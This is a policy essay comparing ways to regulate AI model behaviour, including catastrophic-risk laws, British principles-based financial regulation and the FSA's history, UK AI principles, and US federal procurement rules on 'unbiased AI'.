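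Inside Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Each report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. If that case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve it. Voters chose none of these people, though they may judge well. By the end of May 2026 the company had updated the policy three more times, and one of those updates revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

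### What others can do about a bad choice

Naming a risk in a law or code seems to affect what developers plan for. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, the list in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) also included harmful manipulation. The Code of Practice names that risk and SB 53 doesn't, so the Code is a likely reason for the addition. Those who draft a law or code can thus get every developer to consider a risk, even if each developer still decides how much manipulation is acceptable.

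Regulators can also reject a developer's judgment. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that, besides recalling models, the European Commission can now demand information about them and access to them. These powers are a serious objection to the third premise, because a developer that expects the Commission to reject its limit may choose a stricter one from the start. Agencies can also influence companies without formal orders. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* observes that they often monitor, shape and even informally manage large companies' compliance systems.

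These powers require staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Even so, they called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit and warned that nobody there was assigned to track developments at the frontier. A regulator that rejects a limit as too lenient also needs its own view of what would be acceptable. If the statute gives it no guidance, the regulator, rather than the legislature, takes over the value choice from the developer. Informal pressure is also harder for the public to see.

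Auditors are less likely to challenge the choice itself. They usually check whether a company followed its own rules, and Anthropic says the yearly outside review of its policy will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviewers of its risk reports have a broader task and can publicly disagree with the company's reasoning, but the policy guarantees a full review only in limited circumstances. Some proposals would license private verifiers and have government set the results they must achieve.

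Courts provide a firmer minimum. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also leaves other legal duties in place, so a court could find a developer negligent even if the developer had followed its framework exactly. But negligence cases usually come after someone has suffered harm and concern particular injuries, so they are unlikely to give developers a general limit before release.

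Supporters of mandated risk management also reply that developers know the most about their models. *Management-Based Regulation* adds that managers are more likely to consider their own company's rules reasonable, which may make them more willing to comply. Both points are good reasons to let developers estimate risks and design safeguards, but not to let them decide how much risk the public bears. A company's engineer may be the best person to estimate the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, but has no special knowledge of whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is low enough. The company also profits from releasing the model, while strangers bear much of the risk.

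Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. In its policy, it acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk management, and says that third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. A public body could then overrule a developer's decision to release a model, although someone would still have to define "dangerous".

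So the argument supports the conclusion that developers choose how much of certain named harms to accept, subject to possible objections from regulators and courts, but not the broader claim that they choose the values. For SB 53 in particular, legislators largely decided which harms matter.

### Behavior outside the catastrophic-risk laws

Most contested questions are not subject to any mandated process. A developer can comply with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act even if its assistant promotes a political party, or lectures someone who plans to swim alone instead of explaining how to prepare. Neither act requires the developer to identify these behaviors as risks, set limits for them or explain its choices.

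The EU's rules extend a little further. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that developers who sign the Code must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they list possible systemic risks, and that the examples include harm to democratic processes. An assistant that systematically misled voters could fit this description, but the developer is the first to judge whether a milder political slant is serious enough to list.

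Developers do work on such behavior voluntarily. Anthropic's Transparency Hub mentions research on political even-handedness, discriminatory outputs and emotional effects. The company also publishes a constitution that describes the values and behavior it wants its assistant to have. Because the document is public, outsiders can read it and object to what it says.

But the laws on catastrophic risk don't require the company to publish that document, follow it or justify changes to it. SB 53 requires a developer to give reasons for material changes to its framework for weapons risks, but not for retraining its assistant to put the swimmer's safety ahead of their freedom.

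## The record of principles-based regulation in finance

A broad duty to treat users fairly would cover much of the behavior that the catastrophic-risk laws leave out, without legislators having to list it in advance. Governments have begun to write broad principles for AI, but British regulators have relied on similar principles in finance since 1992, long enough to show how they work in practice and how they fail.

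### A duty to treat customers fairly

Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes a principle as a general, qualitative rule that expresses its own purpose and usually concerns a firm's behavior. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's main financial regulator until 2013, had eleven Principles for Businesses. Principle 6 required a firm to pay "due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly".

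Black, a law professor, compares Principle 6 with other ways to make brokers carry out customers' orders promptly. A simple rule could require a broker to complete any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but a broker could avoid the deadline by combining small orders into larger ones, and some customers would do better if the broker took longer. A more detailed rule could define its terms and list exceptions, but it would still leave gaps. Principle 6 covers a broker who combines orders to avoid a deadline, but brokers can't tell from its text whether a two-day delay is a breach.

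A measurable performance standard would settle that question in advance. Coglianese and Crum liken principles-based regulation to liability after the event, and the FSA's case against Citigroup shows the similarity. The bank's London traders sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, disrupting several markets for days. No specific rule prohibited this, because nobody had imagined it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took its £9.96 million profit for breaching two Principles, one on due care and one on proper organization and risk management. Unlike a court in a liability case, the FSA could act without an injured person bringing a claim.

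The FSA, not Parliament, wrote Principle 6. Parliament gave the FSA objectives, including consumer protection, and a general power to make rules. It had therefore chosen to protect consumers but had not decided what fair treatment required. An earlier regulator had issued ten principles in 1992, partly to establish its authority over rival regulatory bodies, and the FSA based its own Principles on those.

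### How "fairly" acquired a meaning

The FSA gave Principle 6 most of its content through a program called Treating Customers Fairly. The program set six goals, such as advice that suits the customer's circumstances and no unreasonable barriers to switching products or making a claim. The FSA published examples of good and poor practice, and its supervisors examined how firms designed, sold and serviced their products. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that firms also had to send "mystery shoppers" to check on their own sales staff.

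Supervisors and firms worked out the details in what Black calls regulatory conversations. A firm proposes a reading of the principle, the supervisor responds, and repeated exchanges give both a clearer idea of what to expect. In one dispute, firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA objected that customers often can't judge a complicated financial product and may be happy with an unsuitable one. An AI developer with a duty of fairness could similarly cite user ratings as evidence that its system's answers are fair, but users might rate a slanted answer highly if they didn't notice the slant.

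Private organizations also influenced what fairness meant. Trade associations wrote guidance that the FSA could formally confirm. A firm could cite its compliance with confirmed guidance as a defense against enforcement, and the FSA would not punish a firm just for departing from the guidance. Consultants sold firms ready-made systems for showing that they treated customers fairly.

The FSA at first assured firms that it wouldn't take enforcement action for a breach of a Principle alone. It changed its position, and the share of its enforcement actions based only on Principles rose from 30 percent in 2006–07 to 44 percent in 2007–08.

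### Northern Rock and the financial crisis

In September 2007, customers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The FSA had planned "close and continuous" monitoring of the bank. According to Black's account of the FSA's internal review, supervisors monitored it remotely and irregularly, while the rest of the FSA assumed they were monitoring it much more closely. A parliamentary committee called this a "substantial failure of regulation".

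After the wider crisis of 2008, the FSA's new chairman, Lord Turner, blamed the belief, held by many economists and regulators, that markets correct themselves and that firms manage their own risks best. He also blamed politicians for pressing the FSA to keep regulation "light touch" so that London would not lose business to other financial centers. Supervisors had therefore checked whether banks had proper procedures and reporting lines, but left managers to judge whether the business was sound.

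The FSA stopped calling itself principles-based and adopted the label "outcomes-focused". Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA kept all eleven Principles, however, and mostly changed how it supervised large banks. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 percent and began interviewing candidates for influential jobs, rejecting 25 in 332 interviews between October 2008 and January 2010.

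### The payment protection judgment

The next test concerned payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if a borrower can't work. Customers complained that banks had sold them policies that were unsuitable or useless. In the year to March 2009, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between firms and customers, upheld 89 percent of complaints about this insurance. In August 2010 the FSA told firms to take the Principles into account when deciding whom to compensate, and to consider customers who had not complained. The British Bankers' Association challenged these measures in the High Court.

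In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (Ouseley, 2011), the banks argued that the FSA could not use a breach of a Principle as a basis for compensation, because customers could not sue over one. They also argued that the detailed rules on selling insurance already specified what the Principles required, so a firm that followed those rules had done enough. Finally, they objected that the FSA had bypassed a special procedure for mass compensation that gave firms more protection.

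The FSA replied that detailed rules always leave gaps. For example, no specific rule prohibited a bank from selling a policy to a customer it knew could never claim. The banks answered that such a sale would breach the Principle on integrity, but that the FSA could not use the Principles on fairness and clear communication to add to detailed rules about what information to provide.

The judge rejected the challenge on all grounds. He held that the Principles can impose duties on a firm beyond those in the detailed rules. Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis selling* (2011) gives an estimated cost to the industry of £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. The banks decided not to appeal, according to New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011). The FSA said there had been more than 1.5 million complaints by then.

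Karen Brown, in *Precedent set for how ‘priciples-based’ regulation*, considers the decision controversial because it let the FSA apply broad principles retrospectively. The FSA's handbook had warned firms that its detailed rules did not cover everything the Principles required, so banks knew that they might have to do more for customers than the rules specified, but it was harder to know how much more. The banks cited a 2006 case in which the ombudsman had rejected a complaint about a policy's refund terms because the paperwork disclosed them. In later cases, the ombudsman ruled against firms whose policy summaries appeared to meet the specific disclosure rules, but it denied having changed its approach.

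### Bad principles or light supervision

The Principles may have contributed to the banking crisis by imposing vague duties that let firms take excessive risks and gave supervisors little to enforce. Alternatively, the Principles may have been adequate, but supervisors may have barely applied them to the largest banks.

Black leans toward the second explanation. The FSA supervised sales to ordinary customers intensively under Principle 6, but did nothing comparable to check whether banks were financially sound. Its system for ranking risks did not use the Principles, which the FSA mostly applied later, when it was considering penalties. She suggests the problem was arguably that the FSA was "not principles based enough". Detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either.

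Payment protection insurance complicates this explanation. Banks sold it to ordinary customers, in the part of the market where the FSA was most active. Both Principle 6 and detailed rules applied, yet in 2008 the ombudsman service's chairman reported "widespread and regular failure" to comply with the FSA's rules and insurance law. The case shows that adding detailed rules to a principle doesn't always prevent misconduct. It doesn't rule out Black's explanation, though, because the FSA had regulated insurance sales only since 2005 and firms were still putting its fairness program into practice. The Principles were more useful afterward, when customers sought compensation.

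To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar firms that follow the same principles under different levels of supervision. They would also need to compare firms that follow principles with similar firms that follow detailed rules under equally close supervision. If closer supervision reduced failures under both kinds of rule, and the kind of rule made little difference, light supervision would be the better explanation. British experience doesn't provide these comparisons, because the retail market and wholesale banking differed in their products and political pressures, and the FSA changed its staffing, penalties and methods at about the same time.

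The explanations may also overlap, because principles can themselves lead to lighter supervision. A manager can dispute an inspector's finding that a system of work is not "safe" more easily than a finding that a fire door is the wrong size. The FSA also had a legal duty to consider the responsibilities of firms' managers, and increasingly cited it to justify leaving business decisions to them. A good study would therefore also count, under each kind of rule, how often equally well-staffed supervisors intervene and how often firms then change what they do.

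### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over most of the FSA's work on how firms treat customers, later introduced a broader obligation called the Consumer Duty. The main deadline for firms was July 2023, according to Linklaters' *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration*. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) explains that firms must meet a high standard of consumer protection and monitor whether their customers are getting good outcomes. The Duty therefore combines a broad principle with a management-based requirement to monitor outcomes.

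The latest evidence mostly concerns this monitoring. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of 56 firms (the number comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty*). According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026), some firms had not clearly defined good and poor outcomes, and some relied on figures only weakly connected to how customers fared, such as conversion rates (the share of potential customers who buy). CMS's *FCA Review* reports that firms in a separate FCA review, of products and services, couldn't show whether their changes had helped customers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026) reports some improvement, with firms' boards overseeing the work more closely, though the quality of their analysis varied.

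None of this measures how much the Duty has helped customers. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare outcomes such as unsuitable sales with what would probably have happened without it. Linklaters notes that many of the FCA's early criticisms of retail banks concerned the banks' evidence rather than their conduct. A bank could answer such criticisms by keeping better records without treating anyone more fairly.

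### How principles turn into rules

The FCA's guidance illustrates one of the seven paradoxes Black identifies: principles can be general in wording but very specific in practice. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026) reports that the FCA said a set of examples created no new requirements but also told firms to assess themselves against the examples, so a cautious compliance officer will probably treat them as rules.

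Regulators can also develop unwritten rules of thumb. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, did not specify how many shares a company had to offer the public when it joined, but the exchange expected at least 10 percent. Insiders knew this figure, but a newcomer might not. Under the fairness program, compliance officers studied FSA speeches for hints of a change in approach, and consultants encouraged firms to adopt similar systems. A legislature that votes for "fairness" may therefore end up with a numerical limit it never debated.

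Black considers trust the most important paradox. A principle gives firms discretion, so the regulator has to trust them to pursue the principle's purpose, and they have to trust the regulator not to punish every honest mistake. Principles can strengthen this trust but can't create it. Without it, firms ask for detailed rules to protect themselves, or calculate whether they are likely to get away with a breach. After the crisis, the FSA largely stopped trusting the managers of big banks, which Black thought might be fatal to principles-based regulation in practice.

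### What makes principles work

Principles-based regulation first requires an active supervisor, because firms can otherwise interpret a broad duty to suit themselves. Supervisors need enough time and expertise to examine what happens to customers as well as whether firms have the right procedures. The failure of Northern Rock shows that the regulator must also check its own work.

Everyone who applies the duty also needs to agree on what it means. In the insurance case, even the two public bodies on the same side disagreed slightly. The FSA accepted that it should not use a Principle to contradict a specific rule. The ombudsman service maintained that it could uphold a complaint despite such a conflict if that was fair and reasonable, though it did not think the situation had ever arisen. A firm that followed a specific rule could therefore satisfy the FSA and still have a complaint upheld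 against it by the ombudsman service.

Penalties must be large enough to make breaches unprofitable. If the FSA had fined Citigroup only £4 million, the bank would have kept almost £6 million of its profit. But if a regulator punishes every minor misjudgment, firms will demand detailed rules. Black proposes that regulators negotiate first and impose heavier penalties on firms that still don't comply.

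Finally, regulators need to publish decisions that explain how they applied the duty, so that other firms can learn from them and the public can object. The ombudsman decisions that Ouseley saw did not clearly analyze whether a firm had broken a specific rule or only a Principle. Another bank could learn from them that it should explain its refund terms better, but not whether following the detailed rules would protect it.

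## Broad principles for AI in British policy and American federal purchasing

The five principles for AI that the British government set out in a March 2023 white paper are not binding on companies, unlike the Principles that British banks challenged in court, which the FSA could fine a firm for breaking. In the United States, President Trump issued two principles for AI models in 2025, and federal agencies have begun to write them into contracts. This gives the American principles more legal force than the British ones for AI, but only over what the government buys.

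### Britain's five principles

The white paper asked existing regulators to apply the same five principles in their own sectors. The principles were safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Contestability means people should be able to dispute a harmful AI decision. Under the fairness principle, an AI system should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Ministers left each regulator to work out what fairness meant in its own field.

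Parliament did not enact the principles. Ministers had expected to ask it later to require regulators to have "due regard" to them, but in February 2024 they decided to wait and instead asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. The Financial Conduct Authority matched each principle to its existing rules, citing the Consumer Duty under fairness. The Information Commissioner's Office found that the principles closely resembled the data protection law it enforces. The exercise clarified how existing duties apply to AI but seems to have added few new ones.

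The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. By autumn 2026 no general AI act had followed, and the principles were still guidance for regulators.

Their effect therefore depends on whether a regulator already has power over the behavior. If a bank's chatbot steers customers toward unsuitable loans, the Financial Conduct Authority can act under the Consumer Duty. If a general assistant gives one-sided answers about abortion or taxes, no regulator seems to have a clear duty to act, so there is nobody to apply the fairness principle. The British scheme does poorly on the three conditions for authorship when questions are contested. Ministers chose the word "fairness" without defining it, a different word would probably not have changed any assistant's answers, and outsiders have no standard to compare those answers with.

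### Two principles for federal buyers

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

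DEI is the only dogma the order names, and all its examples of biased models concern race, sex or gender. One is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. A model slanted the other way would also break the neutrality principle as written, but a nervous vendor could easily conclude that the government cares more about slant toward DEI.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance, which came out about three weeks late. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), repeated both principles but left out the reference to DEI. The memorandum applies them to any language model that an agency buys, whatever its intended use. National security systems are exempt, and for models under a free open-source license,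 agencies need only check how well the model fits the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

### What a vendor hands over

Vought set minimum requirements for every purchase. The vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, which describes what customers may do with the model, and a summary of how the developer trained and tested it. The vendor must also provide guides for users and a way for them to report outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough for these reports.

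An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can also request the standing instructions, especially those on questions open to interpretation, and a description of what the filters block. It can ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic's test does. Agencies should generally not demand the model's weights.

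A reseller may not have much of this information. Vought acknowledged that agencies often buy models through intermediaries, and that what they can learn in those cases depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

Besides the vendor's inbox, each agency must have its own process for employees to report violations. Employees could report a model that states a false date or gives an unrequested opinion about a candidate. They will probably miss a model that helps one side better than the other, because an employee who asks for a summary of one side's argument doesn't see how well the model would have summarized the other's. The agency could find the difference only by pooling requests from many employees or by running matched tests.

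The order requires contracts to charge the vendor for removing the model if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. Vought told agencies to make the relevant items on his two lists "material to eligibility and payment", so that they could terminate a contract for default if the vendor refused to correct a violation. Those items are documents and feedback channels, so a vendor that withheld its test results would clearly break such a term, but one that handed over results showing a strong slant might not.

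### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department went further in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, 2026. The letter includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. Contracts to manage and operate the department's sites are exempt for now, because the department has not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

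Under the clause, an AI system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". The contractor must test for ideological bias, give the department summary results on request, fix material bias at its own expense and check every year that the system still complies. To be paid, the contractor must comply with the principles themselves as well as supply the documents.

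If the department finds a material breach, it can notify the contractor in writing and set a deadline for a plan to correct the breach. A contractor that misses the deadline may lose payment for the affected work, and the department can also switch off parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or terminate the contract. A poor evaluation could be the most expensive of these penalties for a company that wants more federal work.

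The clause does not set a passing score. It also leaves unclear who writes the tests, since the same sentence describes the test suites as "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined". A contractor could presumably propose a test of expressed opinions that its model passes easily, even if the department meant to test whether the model gives equal help.

The word "viewpoint" also means that the duty to be neutral, read literally, can conflict with the duty to be factual. If an employee asks whether burning coal warms the climate, an accurate answer disadvantages the viewpoint that it does not. The department would probably put accuracy first in this case, but the clause has no rule for separating factual disputes from matters of opinion.

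### How the General Services Administration dropped neutrality

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, so its clause could apply to many more vendors. It revised the clause twice in 2026.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles, and named DEI as an example of dogma. It omitted the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and did not have to show them to the contractor. The draft also barred systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. This ban might have changed more answers than the neutrality duty. For instance, a developer that trains its assistant not to write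 covert political propaganda could have broken the contract when the assistant declined to write it.

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that GSA removed the words "commercial efforts" in the June draft, so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. GSA also dropped the mention of DEI and agreed to reveal its benchmarks when it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the draft listed ways a contractor might embed an ideological judgment, including its choice of training data, fine-tuning and standing instructions. Letson and colleagues list the ban on refusals among the provisions that stayed, but Pullin and colleagues report that it was removed.

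GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for every aspect of another company's model. A trade coalition argued that contractors in such roles cannot generally guarantee a model's neutrality. The objection is fair for a reseller, which can add instructions and filters but can't retrain the model. It is weaker for the developer, though even a developer can only make slanted answers less frequent.

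GSA issued the clause on September 28, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), and it took effect on October 19. The clause no longer prohibits partisan or ideological judgments. Instead, it requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

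Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change with "Hallelujah" and considered the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less satisfied, objecting that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, also reports that contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA deleted the list of principles from the clause.

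The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment. Neither this clause nor the Energy Department's has been in force long enough to have an informative enforcement record.

### Judgments that users can see

The executive order bans encoding judgments in a model, except for those that users ask for or can readily see. This exception matters most when a developer has deliberately given a model an opinion. If an assistant favors unions whenever a federal employee asks about labor law, whether the vendor has broken the ban depends on where the slant came from and who can see it. The Energy Department's clause leads to different results because it exempts judgments that users ask for but not those they can readily see.

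| Source of the pro-union slant | Ban on encoding judgments in the order | Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asked for the union's side | Allowed | Allowed |
| A standing instruction that the app shows to users | Allowed | Breach |
| A standing instruction that only the agency has seen | Unclear | Breach |
| Pretraining text, with no intent by the developer | Allowed | Breach if the slant is systematic |

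The case is unclear because the order requires the judgment to be "readily accessible" to the "end user", while most of the documents on Vought's lists go to the agency. An employee using the assistant to draft a memo can't read the contract file. Yet the order also told the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing standing instructions, specifications or test results. Vought did not define "readily accessible", so a vendor could argue that a long technical document on its website is enough.

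The ban on encoding judgments is therefore largely a rule about disclosure. If the order had told developers to favor DEI unless they disclosed otherwise, a vendor could sell the same model with different disclosures. The neutrality principle also contains the broader requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and the exception does not clearly apply to that requirement. An agency could reject an openly pro-union assistant on that ground, but it would have no measure of neutrality to support its decision.

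Disclosure has some value of its own. An employee who knows that an assistant's answers favor unions can allow for the slant, and an agency can compare vendors before it buys. But a vendor can disclose only the slants it knows about. Ceron and colleagues found that political leanings were usually present before post-training, so many slants may not appear in any instruction or written specification. The word "intentionally" exempts these slants from the ban, even though users see the same answers they would if the slants were planned.

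### What kinds of rule these are

Together, the American documents contain every type of rule except one that prescribes a training method. The June draft came closest, but it listed methods only as ways a contractor might break the ban on ideological judgments.

| Element | Type | Who gives it content |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking and neutrality in the order | Principles | Agencies and vendors |
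| Documents on Vought's lists | Disclosure duty | Vendors |
| Feedback channels | Management duty | Agencies and vendors |
| Energy Department's bias tests and yearly checks | Management duty, because there is no passing score | Contractors and the department |
| Minimum accuracy levels in the Energy Department's requests for bids | Performance standard | Officials, one purchase at a time |
| GSA's duty of "reasonable efforts" | Principle | Contracting officers |
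| GSA's own tests for bias and ideological content | Performance standard if a score decides the outcome | GSA |

A vendor that sells to both GSA and the Energy Department could face a broad neutrality duty in only one of the contracts, even though both agencies apply the same order.

### A president as author

Trump set the two principles by executive order, without a vote in Congress. They apply to software the government buys, and the order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. The government, like any company, can reasonably specify what it wants to buy. But citizens who want different requirements can't seek them through hearings and amendments on a bill, and a later president could revoke the order without a vote. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

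If the president counts as the author, the order partly meets the choice condition. It makes one contested decision, that a federal assistant should not push DEI unprompted, but leaves the agencies, or the contractors that propose tests, to decide whether neutrality means giving equal help or expressing no opinions.

An agency has little control over a model if the vendor can comply by disclosing a judgment. The Energy Department's clause gives more control, because a contractor would have to change a model that failed the tests, and the department could reverse the required change by testing for the opposite value. GSA gave up most of its control over ideology when it removed the neutrality duty, unless officials use the remaining tests to press vendors informally. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that GSA's clause leaves "a little bit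 of room" for an official to force a vendor to act, though less than earlier drafts did.

Even if an agency controls the version it buys, the version the public uses may not change. A vendor can write separate standing instructions for government customers and leave its consumer assistant unchanged. Retraining is more likely to affect both versions, because maintaining two sets of weights costs more than maintaining two sets of instructions.

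The check condition is better met inside government than outside it. Agencies can demand documents and run their own tests, but neither the order nor the memorandum requires them to publish what they learn. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, though a citizen who thinks a federal chatbot is slanted can send a complaint to the inbox.

### Measured against finance

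The FSA's experience suggested that principles need active supervision, a shared understanding of what they mean, adequate penalties and published decisions. Britain's AI principles are supervised only in sectors that already have supervisors. In the United States, supervision falls mainly to contracting officers, who buy many other things and may know little about how models behave. GSA's right to run automated tests is the closest equivalent in either country to the mystery shoppers who checked on sales staff, and it could work well if GSA hires people who can design good tests.

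Neither country has a shared definition of its broadest terms. British regulators can each define fairness differently, which makes some sense because fair lending and fair competition are different things. American agencies have less reason to differ, since an assistant that summarizes a labor dispute does much the same job in any department.

The British principles carry no penalties of their own. In the United States, GSA caps what a contractor must pay for removing a model at 25 percent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would lose at most $500,000 plus the revenue from the rest of the contract. If building a more neutral version would cost $5 million, a vendor with only that order would do better to lose it. A vendor with many federal customers has more to lose, so the clause could influence large companies much more than small ones.

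Vendors would learn most from decisions that explained why one model was acceptable and another was not. Under GSA's June draft, the government had to tell a contractor why it was terminating the contract, but other vendors would not necessarily have seen the reasons. A company unsure whether an expressed opinion or an uneven pair of summaries was the greater risk would have had to ask its own contracting officer, and another officer might have answered differently.

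## Choosing an instrument for each kind of behavior

The Energy Department's neutrality clause applies one broad duty to everything a model tells a federal employee. A legislature could instead choose a different instrument for each behavior, since a rule that works for crisis referrals may work badly for political slant. Researchers have proposed criteria for this choice, based mostly on experience regulating food, chemicals and pipelines. They are useful for AI too, but they assume that people agree on what a rule should achieve.

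### Costs, firms and regulators

*Management-Based Regulation* bases the choice of instrument on how costly results are to measure and how similar firms are. Risk plans suit food plants because results there are costly to measure and firms vary.

| | Firms alike and stable | Firms varied or changing quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Performance standard or prescriptive rule | Performance standard |
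| Results costly to measure | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Where both a performance standard and a prescriptive rule would work, the performance standard is usually cheaper because each firm can find its own least expensive way to comply. The choice matters because officials must pay for research, monitoring and enforcement. If these were free, officials could write an endlessly detailed prescriptive rule and revise it with every new invention, and it would do as well as a performance standard.

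Coglianese and his colleagues on the National Academies study group a longer list of considerations under three factors: the problem, the industry and the regulator. Considerations about the problem include how severe its consequences are and how well people understand its causes. Corrosion on the outside of steel pipes has a well-understood cause and a trusted remedy, usually a low-voltage electric current, so American and Canadian regulators require it. Damage from digging depends more on who lives and works near a pipe. American operators must use a system that lets people call before they dig, and must also write their own damage prevention programs.

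The industry factor includes the size of firms and whether their own interests match the regulator's goals. When the US pipeline regulator extended its management-based rules to local gas distribution, the change affected hundreds of small utilities, many of which complained that they had too few engineers to develop the required programs. They preferred prescriptive rules, which told them what to do. Large offshore oil companies generally preferred the flexibility of management-based rules.

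The choice of instrument also depends on the regulator's budget, staff and legal authority. The US offshore regulator could cover more than 2,000 facilities with about 125 inspectors because they mostly worked from checklists. Auditing a management system takes much longer. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that one audit could take nearly a year with its existing staff.

### Why AI's variety favors risk plans

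Coglianese and Crum in effect put AI in the bottom right cell of the table. They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife with almost countless uses. Models differ in design and training, people use them for very different purposes, and each use brings its own problems. An MIT repository lists more than 1,000 risks. No regulator could write a prescriptive rule or a performance test for each risk in advance, so Coglianese and Crum call management-based regulation "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped" for the job.

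They would still use other instruments for narrow tasks. A car's braking system should pass the same test whether or not it uses AI. They would also vary how demanding the management duties are. A developer whose earlier training methods leaked sensitive information might need closer monitoring or a regulator's approval of its plan.

In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese writes that general principles calling for "fair" or "safe" algorithms are far from workable standards, because someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough.

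The argument for requiring risk plans is strong when nobody has foreseen the danger. A duty to keep looking for problems covers new uses of a model without a change in the law, and planning duties have apparently reduced toxic releases. The argument is weaker when the danger is familiar and people disagree about what to do. If a regulator can't say how safe is safe enough, a management-based rule leaves the developer to decide.

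### When people disagree about the objective

Coglianese and Lazer compare the costs and benefits of instruments "given a specified regulatory objective". They assume that the government generally understands its objectives, even if it can't measure results well. That assumption is reasonable for a tuna plant, where any plan aims to prevent poisoning, so a regulator can ask which instrument prevents it most cheaply.

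Suppose a legislature applies this method to political even-handedness among ten developers. It estimates that a test for equal help would cost everyone a total of $30 million a year, a test for expressed opinions $20 million, and risk plans $10 million. The plans have the lowest estimated cost, but letting developers write them also lets developers choose the objective. If six developers plan for an assistant that expresses no opinions and four plan for one that gives equal help, legislators who wanted equal help get it from only four. The legislature can't choose an instrument by comparing the three costs alone, because the instruments produce different results.

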